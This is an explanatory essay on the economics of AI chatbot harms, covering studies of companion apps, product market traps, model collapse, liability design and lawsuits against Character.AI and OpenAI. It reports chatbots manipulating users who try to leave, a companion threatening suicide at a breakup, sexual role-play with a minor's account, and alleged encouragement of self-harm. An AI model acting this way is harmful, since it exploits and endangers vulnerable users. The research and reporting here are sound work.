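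Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, which gives the app a chance to keep them talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six apps respond. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies to be emotionally manipulative, along with 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's, or 37.4% across these five apps.

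The sixth app, Flourish, never replied manipulatively. It focuses on well-being, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. One app isn't enough to establish that the business model explains the difference, but it is evidence that a companion app can let people leave without manipulating them. It is unclear how much the other companies intended these replies. Language models learn partly from fiction, in which lovers often beg each other to stay, and users create many of the characters on some of these apps. The companies could still have filtered out such replies.

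De Freitas and colleagues then measured whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 Americans talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, or a plainer neutral one, from an imaginary app and rated how likely they were to stop using it.

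| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people talking longer. The promise of "one more thing" worked best, raising the average stay from 16 to 98 seconds, and it worked about as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15. Some of this effect is almost automatic, since people have to reply to find out what the one thing is. Curiosity and anger explained the increase better than enjoyment did. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about 75% of people repeated that they wanted to leave.

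The last column of the table suggests that the market would discourage only some of these tactics. People who read a needy or coercive reply were much more inclined to abandon the app, while "one more thing" had no significant effect on that intention, even though people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tested these replies on its users would probably drop the needy and coercive ones but keep "one more thing". However, people rated a single message from an app they had never used, and they might react differently after reading the same message every night.

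Interviews give an idea of what longer relationships with AI companions can be like. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied 16 people who had a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were between 18 and 25. The companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited partly among people who had posted about their experiences online, so the study can't show how common such behaviour is.

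### Defaults and app stores

People can end up using consumer AI without looking for it. Google builds Gemini into Android phones and puts AI-written answers above many of its search results, and Meta has added an assistant to WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. Default placement can be valuable. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, according to documents from the US government's antitrust case against Google.

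Suppose 5% of 100 million phone owners would install a chatbot themselves, but 40% would try one that was already there. Preinstalling it would then add 35 million users who never decided to get one. Parents who would have refused to install a chatbot for a child may never be asked. But a company that controls the default settings can protect all its users at once, for example by leaving the chatbot off on children's phones until a parent turns it on.

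Companion apps mostly reach phones through Apple's and Google's app stores. The stores have traditionally taken 15 to 30% of what people pay inside apps, although courts and regulators have forced changes in some countries. The stores also display age ratings, which depend largely on a questionnaire the developer fills in. Google Play rated Lovey-Dovey, a companion app that advertises "exciting romantic chats", as suitable for teenagers. Claypool describes Lovey-Dovey as the most lucrative companion app of 2025.

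An app store may gain a little from a lenient age rating, because teenagers remain potential customers. But its main reason for inaction may be that companion apps matter so little to its business. Claypool cites a projection that the 337 companion apps on the market would together earn more than $120 million in 2025. A 30% commission on $120 million would be $36 million, which is very little for Apple or Google. They could afford to be much stricter, but have little financial reason to examine these apps closely.

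App stores can't read the conversations, but they can read public reviews. Rauh and colleagues searched nearly 14,000 reviews on Google Play for the problems they had found in their own tests, and the differences between apps were similar to those in the tests. Apple and Google could run the same kind of search and inspect the apps with the most complaints.

### What Replika and OpenAI each knew

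Replika ran on OpenAI's technology in 2020, and both companies knew something important about the risk. A Harvard Business School case study, cited by Claypool, reports that Replika's research found many of its heavy users were struggling with problems such as bipolar disorder, trauma or job loss. Its executives considered turning it into a mental health app but decided against it. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, pointed to the "health and PR risks of catering to people on the edge".

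OpenAI had not trained its model to provide therapy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, tested it with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI therefore knew more than Replika about the model's faults, though less about the people at risk.

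The companies also controlled different safeguards. OpenAI could improve the model for every app that used it. Replika could filter answers, refer users in crisis to support services and decide which features to sell. Signs of users' dependence became obvious when Replika began charging for erotic messages, which was a pricing decision rather than a change to the model.

The split with Replika and the 2021 ban on adult content ended OpenAI's involvement, but Replika's intimate conversations continued. Replika disabled them only in 2023, after the Italian authorities began an investigation, and later restored erotic role-play for some users. If an app can find another model, a supplier that withdraws loses revenue without necessarily protecting users. Suppliers who expect this have less reason to refuse such apps, although they may still want to protect their reputation.

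### Why each company may leave the work to the others

Responsibility can be even more divided when a store or a phone maker is also involved:

| Layer | Information available | Revenue | Possible safeguard | Reason to rely on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Text that apps send, but often not the user's age or history | Fees for every answer | Safer training and filters for all apps | The app knows its users better |
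| App | Conversations, habits and payments | Subscriptions, purchases and ads | Crisis responses, age checks and simple goodbyes | The supplier trained the model and the store displays an age rating |
| App store | Descriptions, reviews and payments | Commission | Stricter ratings, inspections and removal | The app controls the conversations |
| Phone, search engine or social network | Account details, often including age | Ads, device sales and loyal users | No default access for children, and an age signal for apps | The chatbot's developer controls its answers |

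Even companies that care about safety may omit a safeguard if they expect another company to provide it. Suppose 100 conversations a year become dangerous, and a supplier and an app company could each install a filter that catches 80% of them. If each filter misses conversations independently of the other, the first stops 80 and the second stops another 16. Each filter costs $300,000 a year, and each company saves $10,000 in complaints and lost customers for every conversation that either filter stops. Once one company has a filter, the other would save only $160,000 a year by adding its own, which is less than the filter costs, even though the two companies together would save $320,000.

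A company with the only filter spends $300,000 on it and saves $800,000. Adding a second filter would save a company $160,000, so it won't pay for one if it believes the other company has one. But the second filter would save the two companies a combined $320,000, slightly more than its cost, and would also protect users. Each company would rather let the other pay for the only filter. If both mistakenly think the other has done so, neither has a filter and none of the 100 conversations is stopped. An app that told its supplier exactly which safeguards it had would at least prevent that mistake.

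Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that duties to users should depend on who controls what. Whoever decides what a model is trained to do must set its goals loyally, in users' interests. Whoever monitors it, revises it or decides when to intervene owes users care and good faith, and companies that share control share the duties. Applied to Replika, this would make OpenAI responsible for the model's goals, and Replika responsible for the companion it built and for users it could see were struggling. The principle is less helpful where control overlaps, because two companies that share a duty can still each wait for the other to act. App stores also seem to owe users little under it, because they control access to a companion but not its behaviour.

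Divided responsibility can't explain a missing safeguard when one company controls most of the layers. Meta developed its own models, wrote the rules for its chatbots and put the chatbots in its social networks. Wall Street Journal reporters found that these chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with an account registered to a 13-year-old and mention the user's age, as Claypool recounts. Reuters obtained internal guidelines that allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed that passage after Reuters asked about it. According to the Journal, staff had warned about the risk to minors, while managers, including Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had complained that the developers were too cautious.

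## Peer pressure and lock-in among users

Google, Meta and OpenAI can put a chatbot in front of a billion people, but those people still decide whether to use it. Economists usually infer from such decisions that a product makes its users better off, a principle called revealed preference. This inference can fail if other people's use of the product leaves someone who refuses it worse off than before it existed. A pupil who thinks school was better before AI may still use it once classmates hand in AI-assisted essays, because refusing won't reverse the change and may mean getting lower marks than everyone else.

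### What students would pay to leave together

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found a way to separate the value of using TikTok or Instagram from the cost of being left out. In the summer of 2023 they surveyed more than 1,000 American college students. They asked users of each platform to value a four-week break from it in three situations:

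- The student leaves alone, and everyone else stays.
- The student decides whether to leave after the researchers have offered all other participating students at the same university money to leave.
- All participating students at the university leave, including the one answering.

The students' choices could have real consequences. Each student stated the payment they would need to leave alone. A computer would then draw an offer, and a randomly selected student would get the money only if the offer was at least as high as the amount they had stated. Students who asked for more than they needed risked missing an offer they would have accepted.

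| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others have offers to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

By the usual measure, TikTok is worth $55 a month to its average user, but that user would also pay $24 to have it gone from campus for a month. This is a product market trap, in which people use a product even though they would prefer that nobody had it. A person is in the trap if they would need to be paid to quit on their own but would pay to have everyone quit.

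Relative to a campus without TikTok, using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 to the average user, and quitting while everyone else stays is worth −$79. The average user is trapped because staying is $55 better than quitting alone, even though a campus without TikTok would be better than either. Students who did not use TikTok would have paid $65 on average for the others to quit.

The figures also show which of the two games from the first section the students are playing:

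| TikTok, average user | Others stay | Others leave |
|---|---|---|
| **Student stays** | −$24 | $39 |
| **Student leaves** | −$79 | $0 |

A student does better by staying on TikTok, by $55 if the others stay and by $39 if they leave, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The table is approximate because it combines averages and because students could refuse an offer to leave. But if it is roughly right, friends who agreed to quit together would find the agreement hard to keep, since each would like to be one of the few still on TikTok. Bursztyn and colleagues also conclude that helping people coordinate may not be enough.

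The researchers ran the same experiment on map apps to check that students were not just hostile to technology companies. Students valued the maps whether they imagined leaving alone or together, and only 5% preferred a world without them. When people who wanted a world without their platform were asked why they still used it, the most common reason was fear of missing out, given by 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users. Another 33% of the TikTok users described something like addiction, which peer pressure does not explain. *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) reports UNSW Business School research which found that a platform can keep people without addicting them, as long as being absent is worse than taking part.

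The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. The median Instagram user valued the platform's presence on campus at $10, so the negative average comes from a minority who disliked it a lot. The TikTok result is also puzzling, because 60% of users would have paid for a break across the campus but only 33% said they preferred a world without TikTok. Evidently, more users want a month off with their classmates than want the platform abolished.

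Participants were also unusual, since only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and people who refuse to consider a break probably like the platform more. The campus-wide break never took place because it required two-thirds of a university's students to sign up, and the researchers did not reach that share at any university. They concede that their instructions came close to deception. Still, students in the Instagram survey gave the break a 45% chance of happening on average, so most thought it was possible.

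A company can profit from a trap like this by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's messaging app, which shows messages from Android phones in green, so everyone in a conversation can see who doesn't own an iPhone. In the policy brief *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) add that the first people to join a platform usually benefit from it. The trapped users tend to join later, when staying off the platform would leave them worse off than it would have earlier. A product that made its first users happy can therefore keep growing even when it no longer does so for most new users.

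### What parents would pay for AI

Unlike TikTok, ChatGPT works just as well for someone whose friends don't use it. But schoolwork is partly a competition, and a pupil can fall behind when classmates get help from AI. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, tested whether this risk makes parents want AI for their children. Their two main experiments included 1,992 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

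Each parent named the most they would pay for three months of Claude Pro, worth $60, for their teenager's schoolwork. They gave four prices, assuming that 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. According to an earlier version of the study, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), the researchers selected one parent in 100 and drew a random sum of money. They compared that sum with the selected parent's price for the situation closest to actual use among teenagers. If the price was higher, the parent received the subscription. Otherwise, the parent received the money.

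Parents would pay $1.83 more for every 10 percentage points of use by other teenagers. As use rises from 20% to 80%, the price they would pay rises by $11, or more than 60%. Parents who see four situations side by side may feel they should give four different answers, so the researchers also ran a version in which 186 parents each saw only one. The average price was $17.98 at 20% use and $26.02 at 80%, a smaller but still large increase of about 45% for the same product.

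In two further experiments, hearing that more teenagers use AI did not significantly make parents rate it more highly or oppose a ban more often. It should have done both if parents took other people's use as a sign that AI is good. In one of these experiments, most parents thought that not using AI put their child at a disadvantage, and most would not allow it if other teenagers did not use it.

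The experiment has limits. The researchers excluded half the parents who started it because they did not correctly answer a question about how the pricing worked. The remaining parents responded to a percentage on a screen, which may affect them less than a child complaining that everyone else has the product. It may also affect them more, because the screen gave them little else to think about. Still, the result suggests that an advertisement could raise the price parents would pay, without any improvement to the product, by convincing them that most other teenagers already had it.

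### Why a warning hardly lowered demand

All the parents in the main experiment read that AI improves students' writing and language performance while they are using it. A random half also read about a field experiment in which high school students who had used AI for a semester scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning when they had to work without it.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
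| Average belief about AI's effect on skills | Positive | Negative |
| Willingness to pay | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Would prefer that no student could use AI | 44% | 57% |

The warning lowered parents' estimates of AI's effect by 0.43 standard deviations, enough to turn the average from positive to negative. It also raised support for a ban by 13 points. Yet parents were willing to pay about as much as before, and that amount rose just as steeply as use by other teenagers increased.

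A hypothetical example shows how a parent could respond this way and be consistent. Suppose a parent thinks that a child without AI would fall behind classmates, which would do 10 points of harm, and that using AI would do 4 points of long-term harm. The parent allows AI because 10 is more than 4. A warning that raises the expected long-term harm to 7 points doesn't change that decision, but it does strengthen the case for a ban. If no pupil used AI, no child would fall behind, so a ban would prevent 4 points of harm by the parent's estimate before the warning and 7 points after it.

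This explains why parents would still buy the subscription, but not why they would pay as much for it. In the example, the advantage of buying falls from 6 points to 3, so the price should fall too. Parents may have offered as much because about 93% of the teenagers already had some experience with AI, so refusing them a paid plan might have prevented little of the harm. The warning may also have been too weak. When parents also received a summary of a policy report based on a broad body of research, they offered less on average, although the amount still rose strongly with use by other teenagers. Better information can therefore reduce demand somewhat without removing the peer pressure.

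Many of these parents seem to be in something like a product market trap. Among those who wanted a ban but let their own child use AI, the most common reason was that children without it would fall behind, though only about 20% mentioned this. The study did not measure what parents would pay for every teenager to give up AI, so the size of the trap is unknown. It would also depend on the product. In another experiment, 56% of parents supported a ban on apps that solve maths problems, but only 39% supported one on a tutoring system that guides pupils through the steps. Parents were willing to pay more for either product when more other teenagers used it.

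AI can also help people learn, so parents are not necessarily right to worry. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, these students scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead.

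The benefit depended on how students used the AI. Those who mostly asked it to explain things kept their higher test scores and tended to write better essays a week later. Those who had it do the writing produced better essays at first, but this advantage vanished when they wrote without it. One session with undergraduates can't show how a semester of AI use affects high school students, and the semester-long experiment in the parents' warning tested mathematics, where a chatbot can simply supply the answer. If AI tutoring does help most pupils, parents who buy it to keep up with the neighbours aren't trapped, because the decision is good even if their reason for it is poor.

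### When each person's sensible choice lowers everyone's welfare

In the parents' experiment, each new user makes AI more attractive to the next. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, describe a different problem, in which wider use makes AI less useful but people keep using it. In their analysis, this decline comes from model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that can occur when developers train new models on text generated by older ones.

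People in the model work in pairs, like two students with a joint assignment. Each person can do their share by hand, have AI do it, or do nothing, and both partners benefit equally from whatever either contributes. Working by hand takes more effort than using AI. AI's contribution is as good as a person's when nobody else uses AI, but it gets worse as more people do. People gradually copy whoever is doing better.

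With values that Baumann and colleagues use as an illustration, working by hand costs 2 and using AI costs 1.5. Each person's work by hand is worth 2.25 to each partner. The model then unfolds as follows:

1. Before AI, everyone works by hand and gets 2.25 + 2.25 − 2 = 2.5.
2. The first person to use AI contributes work of the same quality for less effort and gets 2.25 + 2.25 − 1.5 = 3. Others copy this person.
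3. As AI spreads, its quality falls. When half the population uses it, an AI contribution is worth only 1.75 to each partner.
4. Using AI now saves 0.5 in effort and loses 0.5 in quality, so nobody gains by switching in either direction.
5. Everyone gets 2.25 on average, which is less than the 2.5 they had before AI.

People who still work by hand are worse off than before, because they put in as much effort but half of their partners now contribute something worse. AI users do exactly as well as those who work by hand, since otherwise people would still be switching, so everyone is worse off. Baumann and colleagues prove that this happens whenever people would have done the task without AI and some still do it by hand afterwards. A person who went back to working by hand would gain nothing, because most of the benefit would go to other people.

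AI can also raise welfare in the model. The outcome depends on whether people would have done the task anyway and on how fast AI gets worse as more people use it:

| Average payoff | Before AI | With AI, slow decline | With AI, fast decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task people would do anyway | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.25 |
| Task people would otherwise skip | 0 | 1.6 | 0.375 |

Baumann and colleagues use "busy-work" to describe the best case for AI: tasks that people would skip and that AI stays good at, such as automated transcription. They call the harmful case "poetry", which also covers fiction, journalism and scientific research. Habits can keep people from limiting AI to busy-work, even though doing so would seem sensible. In a second version of the model, people divide their time between the two kinds of task and use the same approach for both. AI saves them a lot of effort on busy-work, so more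 of them adopt it and then use it for poetry as well.

With the paper's example values, 40% of people use AI if they spend all their time on poetry. If they spend a quarter of their time on busy-work, about 67% use AI for everything, and the average loss on the poetry rises from 0.12 to 0.47. But when busy-work takes up more than about 63% of their time, AI makes people better off, because without it they would do neither task.

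People who get into the habit of using AI for one task probably don't automatically use it for others. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey of students at Middlebury College in the United States, found that 79% of those who used AI had it summarise texts, but only 25% said they used it to write essays. Some may have been unwilling to admit to using it for essays, but the gap is probably too wide for that to explain all of it. Baumann and colleagues find a similar, weaker effect when habits are less rigid.

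The assumption that AI gets worse as use spreads is more doubtful. Chatbots have become much more capable while the number of users has passed a billion, and developers can select the text they train on. However, the proof applies whatever causes quality to decline with wider use. It would apply, for example, if students who relied on AI gradually became worse at spotting its mistakes and so handed their partners poorer work.

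### Do students know how many others use AI?

Peer pressure to use AI depends on how many people seem to use it, and students may overestimate that number. In an anonymous survey of 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago, reported by The Hechinger Report, 60% said they used AI, but respondents believed that 90% of students did. In *Insights from Social Shaping Theory* (2024), students in a programming course rated their own use of language models at 3.5 out of 5 and their classmates' use at 4.3.

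Students seem to overestimate how much others use AI, perhaps because they keep seeing it on other people's screens. If students' willingness to pay resembled the parents', a 30-point overestimate would add about $5.50 to what a student would pay for three months. Research on alcohol has found similar errors. Students who think everyone else drinks heavily are more likely to drink heavily themselves, and some colleges responded by publicising how many students drink moderately.

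University of Chicago researchers suspect that the students mostly understated their own use. *Are students hiding their AI use* describes a second survey, in which undergraduates attributed the gap to shame and fear of seeming unable to do the work. If actual use is close to 90%, students already estimate it accurately, and a college that tried to reassure them with the 60% figure would mislead them.

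The gap between students' reported AI use and their estimates of their peers' use seems to be larger for less respectable uses. At Middlebury, 62% of students said they used AI for schoolwork at least occasionally, and students guessed that 64.5% of their peers used it regularly. The same study cites a survey at Dartmouth College in which 66% of students said they often had AI explain difficult concepts and guessed that 72% of others did. In the Dartmouth survey, 17% said they used AI to draft essays, but they believed that 63% of others did. Students could be underreporting their own use for essays or overestimating their peers' use, and either would produce a gap like this. Peer pressure is easier to establish, since about 40% of the Dartmouth students felt they had to use AI for assignments because so many others did.

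People can also underestimate how much others use AI. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that Americans did this for AI-written messages, and thought their friends and relatives were less likely to use AI this way than the general population. It is hard to tell from a friend's message how they wrote it. Peer pressure should therefore be strongest where use is visible and the results are easy to compare, as they often are at school.

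### Memory and the cost of switching

People may also stay with a chatbot because a new one would have less information about them. This is one of the switching costs behind companies' first-mover advantage. Suppose a rival offers a safer chatbot that is worth $4 a month more to a long-standing user, who would need 10 hours to give it the information the old one has. If the user values each hour at $5, switching would cost $50 and take more than a year to pay off. For someone who has used the old chatbot for a week and would need only an hour, switching would cost $5 and pay off in about five weeks. The old chatbot's company would still have to compete for new users, but it could fall behind a rival on safety without losing many long-standing users, who are also the ones who have told its chatbot the most about themselves.

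Users can easily move some personal information by asking the old chatbot for a summary and pasting it into the new one. They can also use several chatbots at once, like the Reddit users who checked ChatGPT's praise against Claude and Gemini. Paid subscriptions probably keep few students from switching, since only 11% of AI users at Middlebury paid for any AI service.

Inertia may matter as much as memory. Most Middlebury students used ChatGPT, and only 10% knew that the college gave them free access to Microsoft Copilot. Students who don't know about an alternative won't switch to it, however easy switching would be. The method used for TikTok could help separate these causes. Researchers could ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up a chatbot for a month, and how much to keep using it with its memory erased. If the two amounts were close, memory would account for most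 of what keeps them using the chatbot.

### Why companionship may be different

Peer pressure is a much less convincing explanation for why people use companion apps. A teenager who talks to an AI companion at night gains no advantage over classmates, who may not know about it. Someone who doesn't use one has little reason to fear missing out. Loneliness or distress could lead a person to use a companion app even if nobody else did.

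In that case, whether other people had the app would make little difference to a user, so the usual measure of value and the one for a product market trap would give almost the same result. The app could still be bad for its users, who might misjudge what a flattering chatbot does to them or find it hard to stop using it. Switching would also be hard, because a summary can pass on facts about the user to a new app but can't easily reproduce the old companion's character.

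A trap could still develop if AI companions began to replace friends. A teenager whose friends confide in chatbots has fewer people to talk to, and so might turn to a chatbot too. Researchers could test for this by asking teenagers how much money it would take for them to quit a companion app alone, and how much they would accept or pay for their whole school to quit.

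## Who pays when a product does harm

When users find it hard to leave a chatbot, or don't notice the harm it does them, its maker may lose few customers over a missing safeguard. Legal liability can give the company a financial reason to add one. In the first section's example, a company leaves a $2 million crisis response out of its companion app because it would bear only $1 million of the $5 million in harm. If the law made the company pay for more than $1 million of the rest, adding the crisis response would save it money.

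### How much a company should pay

It might seem that a company should pay for all the harm its product does, but this can make it too cautious. Choi and colleagues, whose model of two rivals appeared earlier, also consider a company that has no rivals. A safe product earns the company 1 and is worth *C* to consumers. An unsafe product does total harm *D*, of which the company pays *L*. The company's interests match society's when

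*L* = *D*/(1 + *C*)

The company receives 1 out of every 1 + *C* units of benefit, so it should bear the same fraction of the harm. If it paid for all the harm but received only part of the benefit, it would hold back some products that do more good than harm.

Suppose that a safe product gives the company a benefit of 1 and everyone else a benefit *C* of 3, and that an unsafe product does harm *D* of 8. The company gets a quarter of the benefit from a safe product, so its liability *L* should be a quarter of the harm, or 2. If the company has one chance to release the product and can't test it first, it will release it when the risk that the product is unsafe is below 1/(1 + *L*). With *L* at 2, that threshold is one third, which is also the risk below which release is worthwhile for society.

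| Liability | Share of the harm | Company releases if the risk is below | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 2/3 | Too many releases |
| 2 | 25% | 1/3 | Same choice as society's |
| 8 | 100% | 1/9 | Too few releases |

If the risk of harm is 50%, a company with a liability of 0.5 expects to gain 0.25 from releasing a product, even though society loses 2 on average. If the risk is 20%, a company with a liability of 8 expects to lose 0.8, so it withholds a product from which society would have gained 1.6 on average.

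The same formula gives the company the right incentive to test. Suppose there are two equally important periods, and a test during the first would catch 80% of unsafe products. Society does best if the company releases immediately at a risk below 38%, tests first at a risk between 38% and 71%, and abandons the product if the test finds a fault or the risk is higher still. A company with a liability of 2 would do exactly this. With a liability of 0.5, it would skip the test at any risk up to 71%, which covers every case in which society wants one. (With rivals, a race can lead to early release even when liability is right.)

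The share of the harm a company should pay for depends on how much its product benefits users. The maker of a health chatbot that helps many people who can't see a doctor should pay a smaller share, while the maker of a companion app that gives its users little lasting benefit should pay for nearly all the harm. But the benefit of a flattering chatbot is hard to measure, because people may value its advice more than they should.

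Courts don't use this formula. When they hold a company responsible for an injury, they generally aim to compensate the victim in full, without a discount for the good the product does other people. The company's decision depends on how much it expects to pay on average. If a quarter of the victims in the example won full compensation, the average would be the ideal 2. If only a quarter sued and a quarter of those won, it would be 0.5. A company can therefore have good incentives even if some harm goes uncompensated, though the victims who get nothing still bear their losses.

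### The Garcia case

A lawsuit against Character.AI led to one of the first rulings on whether a chatbot's maker can owe damages. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on one of its chatbots. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she also alleged that the app was designed to manipulate users and misrepresented itself as a real person.

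The company's main defence was that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protected the chatbot's answers as free speech, as it had protected other media from similar claims. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground (Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, 2025). She was "not prepared" to hold that the answers were speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report on Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment website. But she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech.

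Conway also held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. A missing safeguard such as an age check looks like a defect, while a character's political opinion looks like an idea. Sycophancy is harder to classify, because a company can design a chatbot to agree with people, but users experience the result as opinions.

Conway dismissed Garcia's claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but she let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, its two founders and Google, according to Futurism. At this stage, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides whether they could support a claim, so Conway made no finding on whether the app had caused Setzer's death.

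FIRE, a free-speech group, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory" in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The law professor Eric Goldman expected the decision to encourage more lawsuits. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he suggested that early wins might give plaintiffs false hope, but also that litigation might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". The second outcome would be an extreme version of the bottom row in the table, in which companies withhold useful products as well as dangerous ones.

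No higher court decided the question. In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The parties did not disclose the terms, according to an AFP report in the newspaper Dawn. A settlement can make a company pay for harm, but if the amount is secret, other companies can't tell how much a similar failure would cost them.

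The lawsuits against Character.AI may have changed its product even without a verdict. After families began suing, the company added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Senators were also investigating the company by then, so the lawsuits were not the only pressure on it.

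If the allegations in a later case are true, the improvement was slow. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026. In October the state made public previously redacted allegations that the company's chatbots had encouraged users to starve and injure themselves during 2025, after Garcia had sued (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). The circumstances of these conversations remain unclear, and Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour in October 2026.

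### The cases against OpenAI

The best-known private case against OpenAI began in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine sued the company in San Francisco. Their son had died by suicide at 16, and they alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. In court papers, OpenAI denied causing his death. It argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

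*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 20 suits were pending against OpenAI by June 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen suits in California's state courts before adding four more on 14 October. California has grouped many of these cases into one coordinated proceeding, which should reduce the cost of arguing the same points repeatedly. A proposed class action filed in federal court on 13 October concerns OpenAI's collection of children's data.

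States have also sued:

| State | Date in 2026 | Main allegations |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June | ChatGPT is unsafe, played a part in mass shootings and led some users to take their own lives |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | 14 October | OpenAI misled the public about safety, exposed children and other vulnerable users to harm, and collected children's data without proper consent |
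| Texas | 23 October | OpenAI deceived the public about safety and broke a state law that protects children online |

These are unproven allegations. OpenAI responded to the eight suits of 14 October by pointing to its safeguards and saying it continues to strengthen them, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment when Texas filed its suit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026).

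The eight states used the same lawyers, and their complaints share long passages, but each state sued separately in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the claims resemble those that Meta settled with states in August over its social networks. The states describe sycophancy and imitated emotion as ways to manipulate users and increase engagement. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged minors to reveal personal information while sometimes discouraging them from confiding in family or friends. Iowa added a claim about OpenAI's tests of autonomous AI agents, which has little to do with sensitive uses.

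Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general who filed the suit, was running for the US Senate with financial help from Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, according to Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*. This is a reason to wait for the evidence, though it doesn't make the allegations false. It also shows that the amount a company expects to pay can depend on its enemies as well as on the harm it does.

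Most of the state claims concern what OpenAI told the public. A state that sues over deception may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular person's injury, which makes such cases easier to bring. But a company could respond by promising less without changing its chatbot. Arizona's complaint also challenges the chatbot's design, so it could put more direct pressure on OpenAI to add safeguards.

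### Why companies may expect to pay too little

American civil courts generally require a family that sues over an injury to prove that the product more likely than not caused it. This standard can make liability either too low or too high. Suppose that 1,000 vulnerable users would have a mental health crisis in a given year without a chatbot, and 1,200 would have one with it. The chatbot causes 200 crises, but the chance that it caused any particular one of the 1,200 is only one in six. If the families had no other evidence, they would all lose, and the company would pay nothing.

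If the chatbot instead raises the number to 2,500, it has caused 60% of the crises. Every family could then win, and the company would also pay for the 1,000 crises that would have happened anyway. The first situation is probably more likely where distress is common among users for other reasons.

Chat records can help distinguish one case from another. A family that sues over a television programme can rarely show what the victim thought while watching it, but a chatbot may have recorded months of conversation. These records can show that a person's plans developed in response to the chatbot's answers, but not what the person would have done without it. A company can also quote the passages in which its chatbot recommended getting help, as OpenAI did in the Raine case.

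Liability may also discourage some companies from testing their products thoroughly. An internal test that finds a risk may help the company remove it, but may also help a plaintiff show that the company could have foreseen the harm. Liability is less likely to have this effect if courts also treat a failure to test as evidence of carelessness.

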